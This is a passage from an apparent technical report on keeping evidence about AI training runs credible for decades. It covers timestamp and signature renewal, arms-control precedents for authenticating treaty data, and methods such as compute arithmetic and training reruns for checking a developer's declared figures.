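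Encrypted deposits have a similar problem. Gondrom and colleagues point out that an evidence record applies only to the exact bits of a file. If the archive later encrypts the deposited record with a stronger scheme, the old evidence doesn't cover the new file. The developer can avoid this by also timestamping a commitment to the unencrypted record, or by keeping everything needed to reproduce the old encrypted file exactly.

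### Three ways to protect an existing log

Many developers will start this work late, after years of signing logs only with RSA or elliptic-curve algorithms. Kao compares three ways of moving such logs to post-quantum protection: adding a second signature to new records, signing every old record again, or putting old records into Merkle trees and signing only the roots. The figures below are for ten million records, trees of 4,096 records each, and ML-DSA-65 at Kao's estimated speed on one processor core.

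| | Two signatures on new records | Signing old records again | Signing Merkle roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it protect old records? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Post-quantum signatures | 10 million | 10 million | 2,442 |
| Time spent signing | 33 minutes | 33 minutes | Half a second |
| Extra storage | 33 gigabytes | 33 gigabytes | 8 megabytes, plus 3.8 gigabytes if each record keeps its proof |
| What the verifier has to trust | The existing system | The people and machines that signed again | Whoever built the trees |

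Kao suggests Merkle roots for old archives and individual signatures for recent records of higher value. An individually signed record can be sent without an inclusion proof, but it is no harder to forge. Merkle roots also make the slower SLH-DSA practical, because signing 2,442 roots with it would take about eight minutes, instead of 23 days to sign each record individually.

The larger weakness is that none of the three methods includes an outside timestamp. Kao assumes that the operator signs honestly and that nobody has changed the old log beforehand. But the operator still has its old signing key. In 2030 it could rewrite a record from 2026, sign it with that key and put the result under a new post-quantum signature, and every check would succeed. An independent timestamp on the Merkle root would at least prevent rewriting after 2030, and a single timestamp costs almost nothing.

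Kao's methods also deal only with failing signatures. Signing a record again protects the SHA-256 hashes inside it, but not the link between those hashes and the files. If SHA-256 weakens, somebody still has to read the files and hash them with a stronger algorithm.

### Does a new signature break the chain of custody?

The Space Review's *Who will believe the space logs in 2040?* argues that nobody can re-sign decades of satellite logs with a new key without breaking the chain of custody and the trust in the original record. The same objection would apply equally to AI records. It is reasonable if the new signature replaces the old one, because a verifier would then have only the archive's word that the developer had ever signed the declaration.

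Renewal leaves the original signature in place and adds a layer around it, much as a police officer can put a sealed evidence bag inside a new bag without breaking the first seal, which anyone can still inspect. According to BSI, the new signature legally serves only to secure existing declarations and is not itself a declaration of intent, so it needn't come from the original signer or even from an archivist.

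The essay's own remedy also relies on later signatures over older records. It would link new records in a chain and sign a summary of the whole chain with SLH-DSA at intervals, perhaps once a year. The main difference is that the first signature comes within a year, while people who remember the events can still object to a false entry.

The objection has some force when timestamping starts late. If a 2026 log gets its first outside timestamp in 2034, the timestamp can't show whether anyone changed the log in the eight years before. The archive then has to account for those years in the ordinary way, with access records, staff who can testify and copies held by other people.

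### Twelve years of warning for SHA-1

SHA-1 was the standard hash function for signatures when Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack on it in February 2005. Finding two inputs with the same hash should have taken about 2^80 steps, and they showed how to do it in about 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer. That was still too many to carry out in practice. In 2006 NIST told US agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures and timestamps after 2010. In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, released the first public collision, a pair of different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

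Archives had twelve years of warning before the SHA-1 collision. In 2007, Gondrom and colleagues gave "SHA1 valid until 2010" as an example of the information an evidence record might contain. An archive that followed that date would have finished its hash-tree renewal about seven years before the collision.

The collision did limited damage to old records. The method lets someone create two files with the same hash, but not find a second file that matches the hash of an existing one, which nobody has publicly done for SHA-1. A dishonest developer could use the method to prepare two declarations, timestamp their common hash and choose between them later, but an outsider couldn't use it to replace an honest declaration from 2004.

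This history is the best argument that renewal can work, but it would be risky to plan on another twelve years between a theoretical attack and a practical one. Academics published the SHA-1 attack as soon as they found it, and it improved slowly. AI systems now find new results in cryptography, which could shorten that time.

### When nobody announces the break

The December 2026 announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI showed that a warning may leave out what an archive needs to know. A warning may also come after someone else has found the same weakness.

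Attacks on cryptography have been kept secret before. IBM's designers knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers, called differential cryptanalysis, but kept quiet about it at the US government's request. Outside researchers published the method only around 1990. In 2012, analysts found that a spying program called Flame had relied on a forged Microsoft certificate, made with an unpublished variant of a collision attack on the hash function MD5. But the public had known for eight years that MD5 was unsafe, so an archive that heeded the warnings would already have replaced it.

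Suppose that in the example above, a government had secretly been able to forge RSA signatures since 2030. The archive renewed its token in 2033, in good faith and apparently on time. When the secret comes out in 2045, the verifier has to accept that someone could have forged the 2026 token between 2030 and 2033. The chain now proves only that the declaration existed by 2033. That still rebuts a claim that the developer invented it in 2049, but it doesn't help in a dispute over an accident in 2031.

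To guard against this problem, Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two evidence records that use different hash functions, timestamp authorities and signature algorithms. A forger would then have to defeat both records. As with paired signatures, the algorithms have to be different in kind. SHA-256 and SHA-512, for instance, are a poor pair because they share most of their design. For a record made in 2026, an ordinary timestamp token and a newspaper or Bitcoin proof are a better pair than two ordinary tokens, because the newspaper or Bitcoin proof doesn't depend on a signature.

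Renewing early also helps, provided the new layer uses different mathematics. The secret break of 2030 would not have harmed an archive that had added an ML-DSA timestamp in 2028. Since one new timestamp can cover every old token, archives have little reason to wait for official deadlines. An archive with RSA or elliptic-curve tokens could renew them all as soon as it finds an authority that signs with a post-quantum scheme.

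### How a missed renewal shows

A missed renewal is easy to overlook because every signature in the chain can still pass its mathematical check. The verifier can detect the problem only by comparing dates. Under RFC 4998, each token must have been valid when the next one was issued, each hash function must have been secure when its replacement took over, and the newest token must be valid on the day of the check. If forging RSA signatures became practical in 2036 and the archive renewed its RSA token in 2038, the chain has a two-year gap.

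Verifiers may disagree about whether a gap exists. European bodies and NIST in the United States publish lists of algorithms they consider suitable, but the lists don't always give an algorithm the same final year. A renewal in 2036 could be on time by one list and late by another. The archive should save the lists as they stood at each renewal and aim to renew by the earliest final year on any of them.

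The archive can't close the gap later. A forger in 2037 could have made a token that passes the same checks as a genuine one from 2026, so examining the token more closely in 2051 won't show whether it is genuine. Adding stronger signatures won't help either, since they would protect a forgery just as well. The archive should still renew in 2038, because that proves the record existed by then. The earlier date can be proved only with evidence that never depended on the failed algorithm, such as a parallel evidence record, a hash printed in an old newspaper, or a copy that someone else can show they have held since 2026.

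Most missed renewals will probably result from administrative lapses rather than secret mathematical advances. An archive may have five or six successive administrators over 25 years, and whoever is in charge when a warning comes must notice it, know that the proofs need renewing and have the budget to do it. The first edition of ETSI's standard (2019) has a separate section on "cryptographic monitoring". A developer that keeps its own archive would need to assign this monitoring to a named person, and also to an outside custodian in case the company closes.

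## Keeping treaty data credible between states

Under a treaty, each side suspects the other of altering the data, whereas outsiders reading a company's audit trail mainly suspect the company. The state with the monitoring equipment on its soil, which arms controllers call the host, might alter the readings to hide a violation, and the state that receives them, the monitor, might alter its copy to fabricate evidence of a violation. Either could disown genuine data by claiming that its signing key was stolen. If the dispute becomes public, a third party such as the UN Security Council may have to choose between two archives without trusting either government.

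Suppose that in the invented case the developer's government passed the 2026 declaration to a foreign government. In 2051 the developer's government has a copy that lists 15 trillion training tokens, but the foreign government's copy lists 90 trillion. At 90 trillion tokens, the run would have used about 1.08 × 10^26 operations, over the declared ceiling. Whether a judge can tell which copy is genuine depends largely on how the two governments protected the declaration in 2026.

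The simplest protection is a secret key that both governments know. The sender uses it to compute a short tag from the data, and the receiver computes the tag again and compares. This is fast, and large quantum computers would not break it. Mukhortova and Afonin, in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, recommend such tags for the bulk of the data from nuclear inspectors' tablets. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one. Both governments could have produced a valid tag for either version of the declaration, so the judge could not use the tags to decide between them. For critical evidence, Mukhortova and Afonin recommend digital signatures.

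### Seismometers on another state's soil

Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, spent nearly two decades working on how to keep treaty data credible between states. The United States wanted seismometers on Soviet territory to detect underground nuclear tests. Sandia mathematician Gustavus Simmons set out the solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988).

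The instruments would sit in a steel tube at the bottom of a drilled hole filled with concrete. The seismometers would record the vibrations if anyone dug towards them. The concrete wouldn't protect the data once it left the tube, so the equipment in the tube would have to authenticate the readings before sending them.

The host, however, worried that if the package encrypted its data, it could also send military secrets undetected. Public-key signatures suited both sides because the package could send its readings unencrypted with a signature attached. The host could read everything and check the signature with the public key, but couldn't forge one because the secret key was in the tube. Older tags with unbreakable security would have needed fresh secret key material for every message, which was impractical for about 100 million bits a day. The two sides also had no third party they both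 trusted to supply the keys.

A government could still disown a signed reading by saying that the official in charge of the key had defected, so the designers had the package generate its own key after both sides had sealed it. But the builder could have hidden an extra function in the package. One proposed remedy was for the builder to make several packages and let the other side choose some to take apart.

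Simmons went further by linking several authentication channels, so that each participant has to trust only the part it supplied. If the host, the monitor and a neutral state each supply one channel, a forgery goes undetected only if all three conspire. If the host publishes its own key in 2040 to disown its old data, the other two channels still support the record. Nothing has to be kept secret from any participant, and an outside judge can check the result.

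The paper calls this a complete technical solution, but that assumes the measuring equipment works and that cheating can happen only through the data. If all three channels use RSA, a large quantum computer could forge readings, which would otherwise take a conspiracy of three governments. Readings that have to last for decades would also need outside timestamps and several copies, like any other long-lived records.

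Signatures can also leak secrets. In the late 1970s the United States considered moving 100 missiles around among 1,000 silos, with a Soviet sensor in each silo to report only whether it was occupied. Ten bits hidden in a sensor's signature would have been enough to identify its silo, and some signature schemes can hide that many in the random number the signer picks each time. RSA can be used without a random number. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA both allow one, so states that replace RSA in treaty equipment will face this problem again.

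*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a more recent device that lets the host see signed data before the monitor does and remove sensitive parts without making the monitor doubt the rest. A host may accept monitoring more readily on those terms. But a verifier in 2051 would find gaps in the record, so the archive should keep a note of what the host removed and why the monitor agreed.

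### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. It is still not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, but its preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, already operates more than 300 monitoring stations. Also in 1996, Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key methods for treaties with many members, and signatures at every critical station. If the treaty's more than 180 signatory states had shared a secret key, any government that could check the data could also have forged it.

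Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) outlines how the signing works:

1. A security token at the station generates the key pair, and the operators send the public key to a certificate authority.
2. The station divides its data into short frames and signs each one with ECDSA.
3. The International Data Centre in Vienna and the states' own data centres check the signatures.
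4. If a signature fails, the Vienna centre doesn't use that data to detect explosions.

The equipment sits in a locked vault or cabinet with a switch that detects opening, and seismic and other waveform stations report the switch's state in their data stream. Commands to the stations must also be signed. The system is still in use. In April 2026, CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* taught operators how to generate keys and install certificates.

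A signature can't show that the sensor measured what it should have, so analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background readings and compare its signals with those of other stations. A host trying to hide an explosion would have to falsify its own station's data convincingly and explain what neighbouring countries' instruments recorded. For an AI treaty, the nearest equivalent would be power or network measurements from equipment the host doesn't control.

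The treaty's arrangements for storing data would also suit an archive. Under the treaty text published by CTBTO (2023), host states own and operate the stations, and the organisation pays for authentication. Its secretariat must store all raw and processed data and give every member equal access. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) warned that the Vienna centre could be a single point of failure. National data centres reduce that risk if they keep the data they receive, because a forger would then have to change copies held by rival governments. Those copies still need renewed timestamps because the stations sign with ECDSA.

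In August 2019, several Russian stations that detect radioactive particles stopped sending data after a fatal explosion at a navy test site in northern Russia. Later that month, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization announced that two of them had begun sending the missing readings. A valid signature on a late reading shows that the station's key signed it, but doesn't explain the delay or show that nobody interfered with the equipment in the meantime. The archive should therefore record when each reading arrived as well as the station's own timestamp.

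### Why the people mattered more than the mathematics

In *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, Crawford and Chadwick describe a similar project, which began in 1999 at an international environmental monitoring body that they do not name. They report that its member states would not let the organisation vouch for data on their behalf, so no single person could control any important step. When a station generated its key, observers watched and sent the public key to headquarters in signed messages. A minimum number of approvers then had to agree before the station received a certificate.

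Politics even influenced the choice of algorithm. Several members preferred DSA, an American signature standard, because RSA can also encrypt messages and they didn't want to be responsible for spreading encryption technology. At the time there was no practical way to split a DSA key among several holders, so the organisation relied on several people approving each certificate instead.

The system worked at the sites that had it, which were a quarter to a third of the total. But users who understood it disliked the extra work, and those who didn't understand it tended to think the burden outweighed the benefit. Crawford and Chadwick conclude that distributing trust mostly means distributing it among people. An AI treaty would probably face the same problem, since most diplomats and inspectors are not cryptographers.

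The organisation had not settled how to replace old keys. It had set a minimum key life of five years and expected better technology by then. Under a preliminary plan, the old key would sign the certificate request for the new one. Some stations couldn't keep using the old key while they waited for the new certificate, so their data would have had no confirmed status until it arrived. A station that changed keys every five years would use five keys over 25 years. A later verifier would need all five certificates and an explanation of any period between them, because an administrative delay could look like tampering 20 years later.

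### A full declaration, revealed in steps

Some states won't hand over a full declaration because it would also be a list of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a way around this for North Korea. The country would commit to a complete list of its nuclear and missile sites at the start of negotiations but reveal the entries one at a time. At first, its diplomats would need to hand over only one hash, short enough to write on a piece of paper.

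The hash is the root of a Merkle tree with one entry for every point on a map grid. At a spacing of one minute of latitude and longitude (about a mile), covering North Korea takes 7 × 6 × 60², or 151,200 points. Each entry is a commitment to either a description of what is at that point or a statement that nothing is there, and outsiders can't tell which. Philippe and colleagues expected 100 to 200 real sites. The tree has 18 levels, so opening one entry requires 18 hashes, or 576 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long, and reveals nothing about the other points.

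Each entry for a real site also has layers. The outer layer might give the site's type and status, along with a hash of an inner layer that lists warheads and plutonium. North Korea could reveal the outer layer in one round of talks and the inner one just before an inspection. The outer layer also contains a nonce from the inspecting side to show that the commitment is fresh.

The blank entries help to show whether the list is complete. If American intelligence suspects there is a site in a particular valley, the United States names the coordinates and North Korea opens that entry. If the site is listed, the inspectors can leave it for a routine visit. If the entry is blank, they make a special visit, and North Korea can't claim afterwards that it had declared the site.

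How much confidence the inspections provide depends on who chooses the order of the sites. Suppose the list has 150 sites, including 10 false entries. If inspectors pick 30 at random, they have about a 90% chance of picking at least one false entry. North Korea could leave those 10 until last if it chose the order. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea might prefer to start with sites that outsiders already know about.

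For repeated declarations, the state would sign each new commitment together with a hash of the previous one, binding the state to its whole history of declarations. If the parties distrust each other's cryptography, each can propose a hash function, and they can combine the two so that the result is secure if either one is. If doubts arise about the hash functions, the state can make new commitments with stronger ones. It could also try to change some hidden entries when it does so, so the inspecting side should keep the old root and require every entry opened later to match both the old root and the new one. As with other renewals, this check works only if nobody could break the old hash function when the state made the new commitment.

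As with any commitment, the declaring state has to keep the hidden entries and their random numbers. Otherwise a verifier 25 years later will have only 32 bytes that nobody can open.

North Korea never adopted the scheme, but researchers have since proposed related ones. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) describes how a state without a treaty partner could show that it was keeping to a limit on missiles. It would periodically open empty silos to satellites, using public random numbers to choose which ones. Perry and Zhukov's *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes giving each warhead a cryptographic "passport" and using zero-knowledge proofs to show that the arsenal complies with a treaty without revealing details of the warheads. Philippe and colleagues say that their escrow could work for any agreement that involves sensitive information, so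 it would seem to suit declarations of AI data centres.

### What the main AI proposals say about records

No AI treaty with this kind of verification was in force in early December 2026. The United States and China have published no arrangements for exchanging records through their new incident channel. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, relies on its members' own reports.

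Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. Their paper assesses the layers as ways to monitor current activity. The layers would probably be useful in rather different ways as evidence in 2051.

| Layer | What might remain in 2051 | Likely weakness as old evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed logs of what the chips ran | Someone may have found a flaw in the chips |
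| Taps on network cables | Hashes of the traffic | The operator may have deleted the traffic itself |
| Sensors such as power meters | Measurements | They mean little without the reference recordings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Written statements | Nobody may be able to question the writer |
| Interviews with staff | Transcripts | The interviewer may not have asked what matters now |
| National intelligence | Whatever the agency releases | The agency may refuse to say how it knew |

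Layers that are independent in 2026 may not stay that way. If the chip logs, traffic hashes and power measurements all rely on the same signature scheme, one mathematical discovery could undermine all three. The interview records would remain credible, provided somebody had kept them on paper or timestamped them separately.

Baker and colleagues also suggest a way to link testimony to a digital record. An employee would read the parts of a declaration about their work on a computer that both sides supervise. The verifier would see only a hash, which would confirm that the employee had read the same declaration the verifier had received. If the inspectors kept a signed note of the employee's answer, a verifier in 2051 would know that someone who worked on the run had confirmed or disputed the declared figures at the time.

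Baker and colleagues' main concern about storage is privacy. Training data and users' prompts may include medical records or state secrets, so one option they give is to keep such data only briefly, "perhaps days", especially if checks find nothing wrong. Other options include storing only a random sample and letting the data's owners keep their own logs. Deleting data after a clean check makes sense for routine monitoring, but a later government could not repeat the check and would know only that its predecessor had been satisfied.

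Cost isn't the obstacle to keeping usage data for decades. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data for a month would add about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model. At the prices they use, storing one copy for 25 years would add about 1%, if each drive lasted five years.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies more on registries and inspectors. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Each data centre would also keep a register of its work. The verifier would repeat parts of that work in a computing facility that both sides trust, and check that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

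Harack and colleagues propose putting simple verification hardware into data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to examine secret computations. By 2051 that shared data centre would be old and its chips obsolete.

None of the three proposals gives long-term preservation its own chapter or appendix, which is understandable because the system doesn't exist yet and has no records to archive. But some decisions are hard to change later, such as which signature schemes the equipment uses, whether both sides keep copies, and when they may delete the data. If the negotiators don't discuss these points, the engineers who build the first devices will probably decide them.

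### Could states verify AI within a few years?

Harack and colleagues think that states could already verify many AI agreements, and that five years of serious effort would let them verify the most important kind, rules about what data centres compute.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
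| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

They make their task harder by assuming that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. The optimism still depends on governments paying for the hardware and allowing it into their most sensitive buildings.

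The other two proposals are more cautious about the technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the chip and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress, although whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* found that the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of research. It still argues that states could verify many agreements soon if they allowed enough physical access, because on-site inspectors can often substitute for devices that don't exist yet.

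Two cases from arms control are warnings about claims that something did not happen. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and ran a large secret weapons programme for most of the next 20 years. Iraq, by contrast, destroyed many of its banned weapons in secret in 1991 and later couldn't document what it had destroyed. Its claim to have no stockpiles left was true, but UN inspectors could not confirm it. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, and their search teams found no stockpiles.

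The disagreement about AI depends partly on whether large training runs are more like missiles, which inspectors can count, or biological weapons, whose laboratories can look like vaccine laboratories. Baker and colleagues point out that AI computing is easier to count than data or algorithms because it is relatively specialised and takes up a lot of space and power. That is a good argument for large declared data centres, but a weaker one for chips that a state bought secretly before the treaty. It would weaken further if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips.

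It seems possible to have a way of verifying declared data centres within about five years if governments want one, but judging whether undeclared ones exist will probably always depend on intelligence. Iraq's experience is a useful warning for archives. It destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and later struggled to prove it. Inspectors in 2026 could still count the chips and question the staff, but those in 2051 would have only what earlier inspectors wrote down. A state that wants to show later that it did not do something therefore needs the other side to check and sign its records while the chips are still there.

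### When a party leaves or a state breaks up

The Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory, and any member could get copies of the pictures. After the United States left in November 2020, Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee in writing that they would not pass on pictures of Russia. It said it did not receive adequate assurances, and left in December 2021. Nobody can take back copies that other states already hold, which is useful for an archive but will worry any government deciding what to share. An AI treaty should therefore say what former members may keep and whether they may still receive new data.

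A host state that has the only copy of monitoring data can withhold it, as Iran did. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying some of the monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras kept recording, but the recordings stayed in Iran, which promised to hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. It never did hand them over, and in June 2022 Iran began removing cameras. The agency later concluded that it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made. The agency needed a copy outside the country from the beginning, even one that it couldn't open without Iran's consent. Encrypting or signing the recordings would not have helped.

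When a state breaks up, its successors may have to agree on who takes over its obligations. The Soviet Union signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in July 1991 and ceased to exist in December, leaving weapons covered by the treaty in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In May 1992 all four signed a protocol with the United States accepting the Soviet obligations, and the treaty came into force in December 1994. It relied mainly on inspections and exchanged data rather than signing keys, so it set no precedent for inheriting a key. If a state that had signed its declarations digitally broke up, each successor might claim the old key or reject it. Other governments would be in a much stronger position if they already held timestamped copies of everything the key had signed.

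A new government may also be more helpful than the old one. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors spent the next decade finding gaps in its declaration. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave inspectors access to sites and documents. Those documents would have been much harder to interpret if the earlier declarations and the inspectors' questions had been lost.

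The inspecting body can also be shut down. In June 2007 the UN Security Council closed the commission that had inspected Iraq's weapons programmes. It asked the Secretary-General to keep the commission's archives and strictly control any information useful for building weapons. An AI inspectorate would leave similar files, including model weights and dangerous test results, and its founding treaty could name their next custodian.

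These cases all concern copies, equipment or obligations, and there seems to be no published account of what a state did with its signing keys after it left a treaty or broke up. Until there is one, it is safest to assume that the keys will end up with whoever controls the building, and that they could have made any signature that lacks an outside timestamp from before the exit or breakup.

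## Checking an old claim about an AI system

By 2051 the developer in the invented case has closed, and a foreign government doubts that the 2026 training run used fewer than 10^26 operations. If the eight records survive in a national archive and with an auditor abroad, and their custodians renewed the timestamps in 2033 and 2043, the verifier might need only an afternoon to check the dates and signatures. Finding out whether the figures were true could take months, and some of the evidence will be gone.

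### From the file back to 2026

The verifier gets the declaration from both custodians, with its inclusion proofs, timestamps and certificates, and checks that the two copies agree. Checking the renewal chain from the newest timestamp back to the oldest shows that the declaration existed in December 2026.

The verifier then checks the developer's signature as of that date. The certificate expired long ago, so ordinary software will reject it unless the verifier sets the date of the check to December 2026 and supplies the revocation lists from that month.

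The chip's signed statement comes last, and in this case it covers the safety evaluation. An auditor appraised the statement in 2026, and the appraisal result includes a hash of the weights the chip tested. If the final weights in the archive have the same hash, the archive holds the model that was tested.

It is easy to read too much into a failure at any of these steps.

| What goes wrong | A possible innocent explanation | What the verifier can still say |
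|---|---|---|
| Nobody can find the declaration | The legal duty to keep it ended in 2036 | If the Merkle tree survives, a record once stood in that position |
| The file doesn't match its hash | Somebody re-saved it in a newer format | This isn't the exact file from 2026, but the other copy may be |
| The 2033 renewal is missing | An administrator forgot it | The record existed by 2043, and its 2026 date holds only if RSA was still sound then |
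| The signature fails | The archive saved the wrong certificate | The text is as old as its timestamp, but its author is unproven |
| The weights don't match the chip's statement | The chip tested a compressed copy | A test took place, but perhaps on a different model |

The second failure is especially easy to misread because a hash doesn't show how large a change is. A different line ending looks as serious as a rewritten token count.

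The verifier can continue the investigation after any of these failures. The figures in an unauthenticated file can still be tested, and impossible figures are wrong regardless of who wrote them. If every check passes, the verifier knows only that the developer made this declaration in 2026, not that it is true.

### Do the numbers add up?

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives 1.8 × 10^25 operations for the declared run. Other records are more likely to list chips and dates than operations, so the verifier converts the figure into chip-hours. If each chip can do 10^15 operations per second at full speed, and the training software keeps it 40% busy, then

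1.8 × 10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 4.5 × 10^10 seconds, or 12.5 million chip-hours.

Suppose the chip-use log lists 20,000 chips running for 26 days. That is 12.48 million chip-hours, an excellent match.

The answer depends heavily on the 40%, which is an assumption. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports some measured values for a small language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could repeat any step. With standard software, the chips reached 40.5% of full speed on one machine with eight chips and 26.6% on six machines connected by a slow network. With Gensyn's own software for repeatable training, they reached 5.1% on the same six machines.

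| Share of full speed | Chip-hours for the declared 1.8 × 10^25 operations | Chip-hours for the 10^26 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 million | 28 million |
| 40% | 12.5 million | 69 million |
| 26.6% | 19 million | 104 million |
| 5.1% | 98 million | 545 million |

The first row is the most useful, although no real training run achieves it. A chip can't exceed its full speed, so it's impossible to perform more than 4.5 × 10^25 operations in 12.5 million chip-hours, however good the software is. The verifier needs to know the chip model and the number format, since many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Even at double speed, the total would be at most 9 × 10^25, still under the ceiling.

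A high total is harder to interpret. A log with 98 million chip-hours could describe an honest run on slow, repeatable software, or a run of 1.4 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilization. It could also include crashed jobs that the developer had to restart. The verifier would have good reason to ask for more evidence but no proof of a breach.

Two estimates for OPEN-1B show how rough the method is. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and trained on about 400 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 3.9 × 10^21 operations. Its 48 chips ran for 27.8 days at a stated speed of roughly 5% of their maximum, which gives 5.8 × 10^21. The second estimate is about 50% higher, though nobody misreported anything. The rule of thumb leaves out some of the work, and the speeds measured with the project's record-keeping switched on imply that the chips ran at closer to 4% of their maximum. An error of that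 size is harmless in the invented case, where the declared total is less than a fifth of the ceiling, but it would matter a great deal if the developer had declared 8 × 10^25.

The same company wrote both the declaration and the log, so if it had made one up, it would have made the other match. The verifier therefore needs either figures from another party or a way to test the computation directly.

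### Running part of the training again

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to check a training record, mainly for disputes over who owns a model. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and records the data used between saves. A verifier loads one saved state, trains on the same data for the same number of steps, and compares the result with the next saved state. The paper argued that forging a record that passes would take at least as much work as honest training.

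That turned out to be wrong. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed ways to produce convincing records with less computation. All seven researchers who wrote the original proposal also worked on the second paper. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that a full remedy depends on a better mathematical understanding of training. An archived proof of this early kind is therefore weak evidence if its author had a reason to forge it.

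Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal, which they called proof-of-training-data. The verifier should be able to catch even a forger who has more computing power than the original run used. This suits treaty disputes, where the forger may be a government. Their tools addressed every attack of this kind published by then, but they say the tools are not provably robust and will miss a change to only a few pieces of data.

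One test from Choi and colleagues would suit an old archive well. Just after a model has trained on a piece of text, it predicts that text unusually well, and the effect fades as training goes on. If a saved model shows no such effect for the data that the developer says it trained on just before it was saved, something is wrong. The verifier only has to run the saved models on a sample of the data, so small differences between old and new chips should hardly matter. Choi and colleagues found the effect in models with up to a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones. Their checks can add as little as 1.3% to the original run's computation.

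Repeating segments takes more computation, but the verifier can choose them at random. If a fraction *s* of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks *k* of them, the forger's chance of escaping is at most (1 − *s*)^*k*. *SciCheck* calculates that checking 29 segments would catch at least 95% of runs in which a tenth of the record is fake. If the developer had saved a thousand checkpoints, each segment would take about 12,500 chip-hours to repeat, and 29 would take 362,500, or 2.9% of the original run. The chance of finding a single altered segment would also be only 2.9%, so sampling offers little protection against a small, deliberate change such as a hidden backdoor.

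These odds assume that every fabricated segment fails when somebody repeats it. SciCheck's tests used models with at most 500,000 parameters, and one partly fabricated segment passed because the allowed error was too large.

The developer in the invented case filed only two checkpoints. If they are consecutive, the verifier can repeat the segment between them in 12,500 chip-hours. If one comes from the middle of the run and the other from the end, repeating the segment takes more than six million chip-hours. An archive that can't keep every checkpoint should therefore keep some in consecutive pairs.

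Successful reruns also can't rule out training that took place between the declared segments, before the first or after the last. This is the most serious gap in a dispute about total computation. SciCheck suggests a partial remedy that takes little computation. The verifier needs only hashes to confirm that each segment begins with exactly the weights that ended the previous one and that the last segment ends with the released model. The verifier also has to know that the run began with random weights, not an already trained model. Choi and colleagues propose that the developer set the random starting values and the order of the data by a procedure that outsiders can check. This is harder for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training.

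The most complete recent test is small. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted three false entries in the records: a wrong value for the model's error, a wrong size for an update, and an entry that concealed a skipped update. The verifier drew ten steps at random and accepted the first seven. It rejected the eighth and stopped, because the recorded update size was zero and the rerun gave about 0.085. Separate targeted checks caught the other two false entries.

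The audit sampled only ten steps but took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training itself, because reaching a chosen step means repeating the steps since the last checkpoint. Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the work by checking steps with unusual reported figures first. This cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests, but raised it by 38% in a third, where the falsified steps looked normal. Their audit budgets also depended on the number of false steps, which a real verifier wouldn't know in advance.

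If an archive keeps only a model's weights, a later verifier can run the model but can't resume its training. Xia and colleagues' checkpoints also included the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data.

### Why honest reruns disagree

AI chips store most numbers with only a few digits and round after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses as an example a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. In that format, adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the chip adds −65,504 and 1 first, it rounds the result back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives a total of 0.

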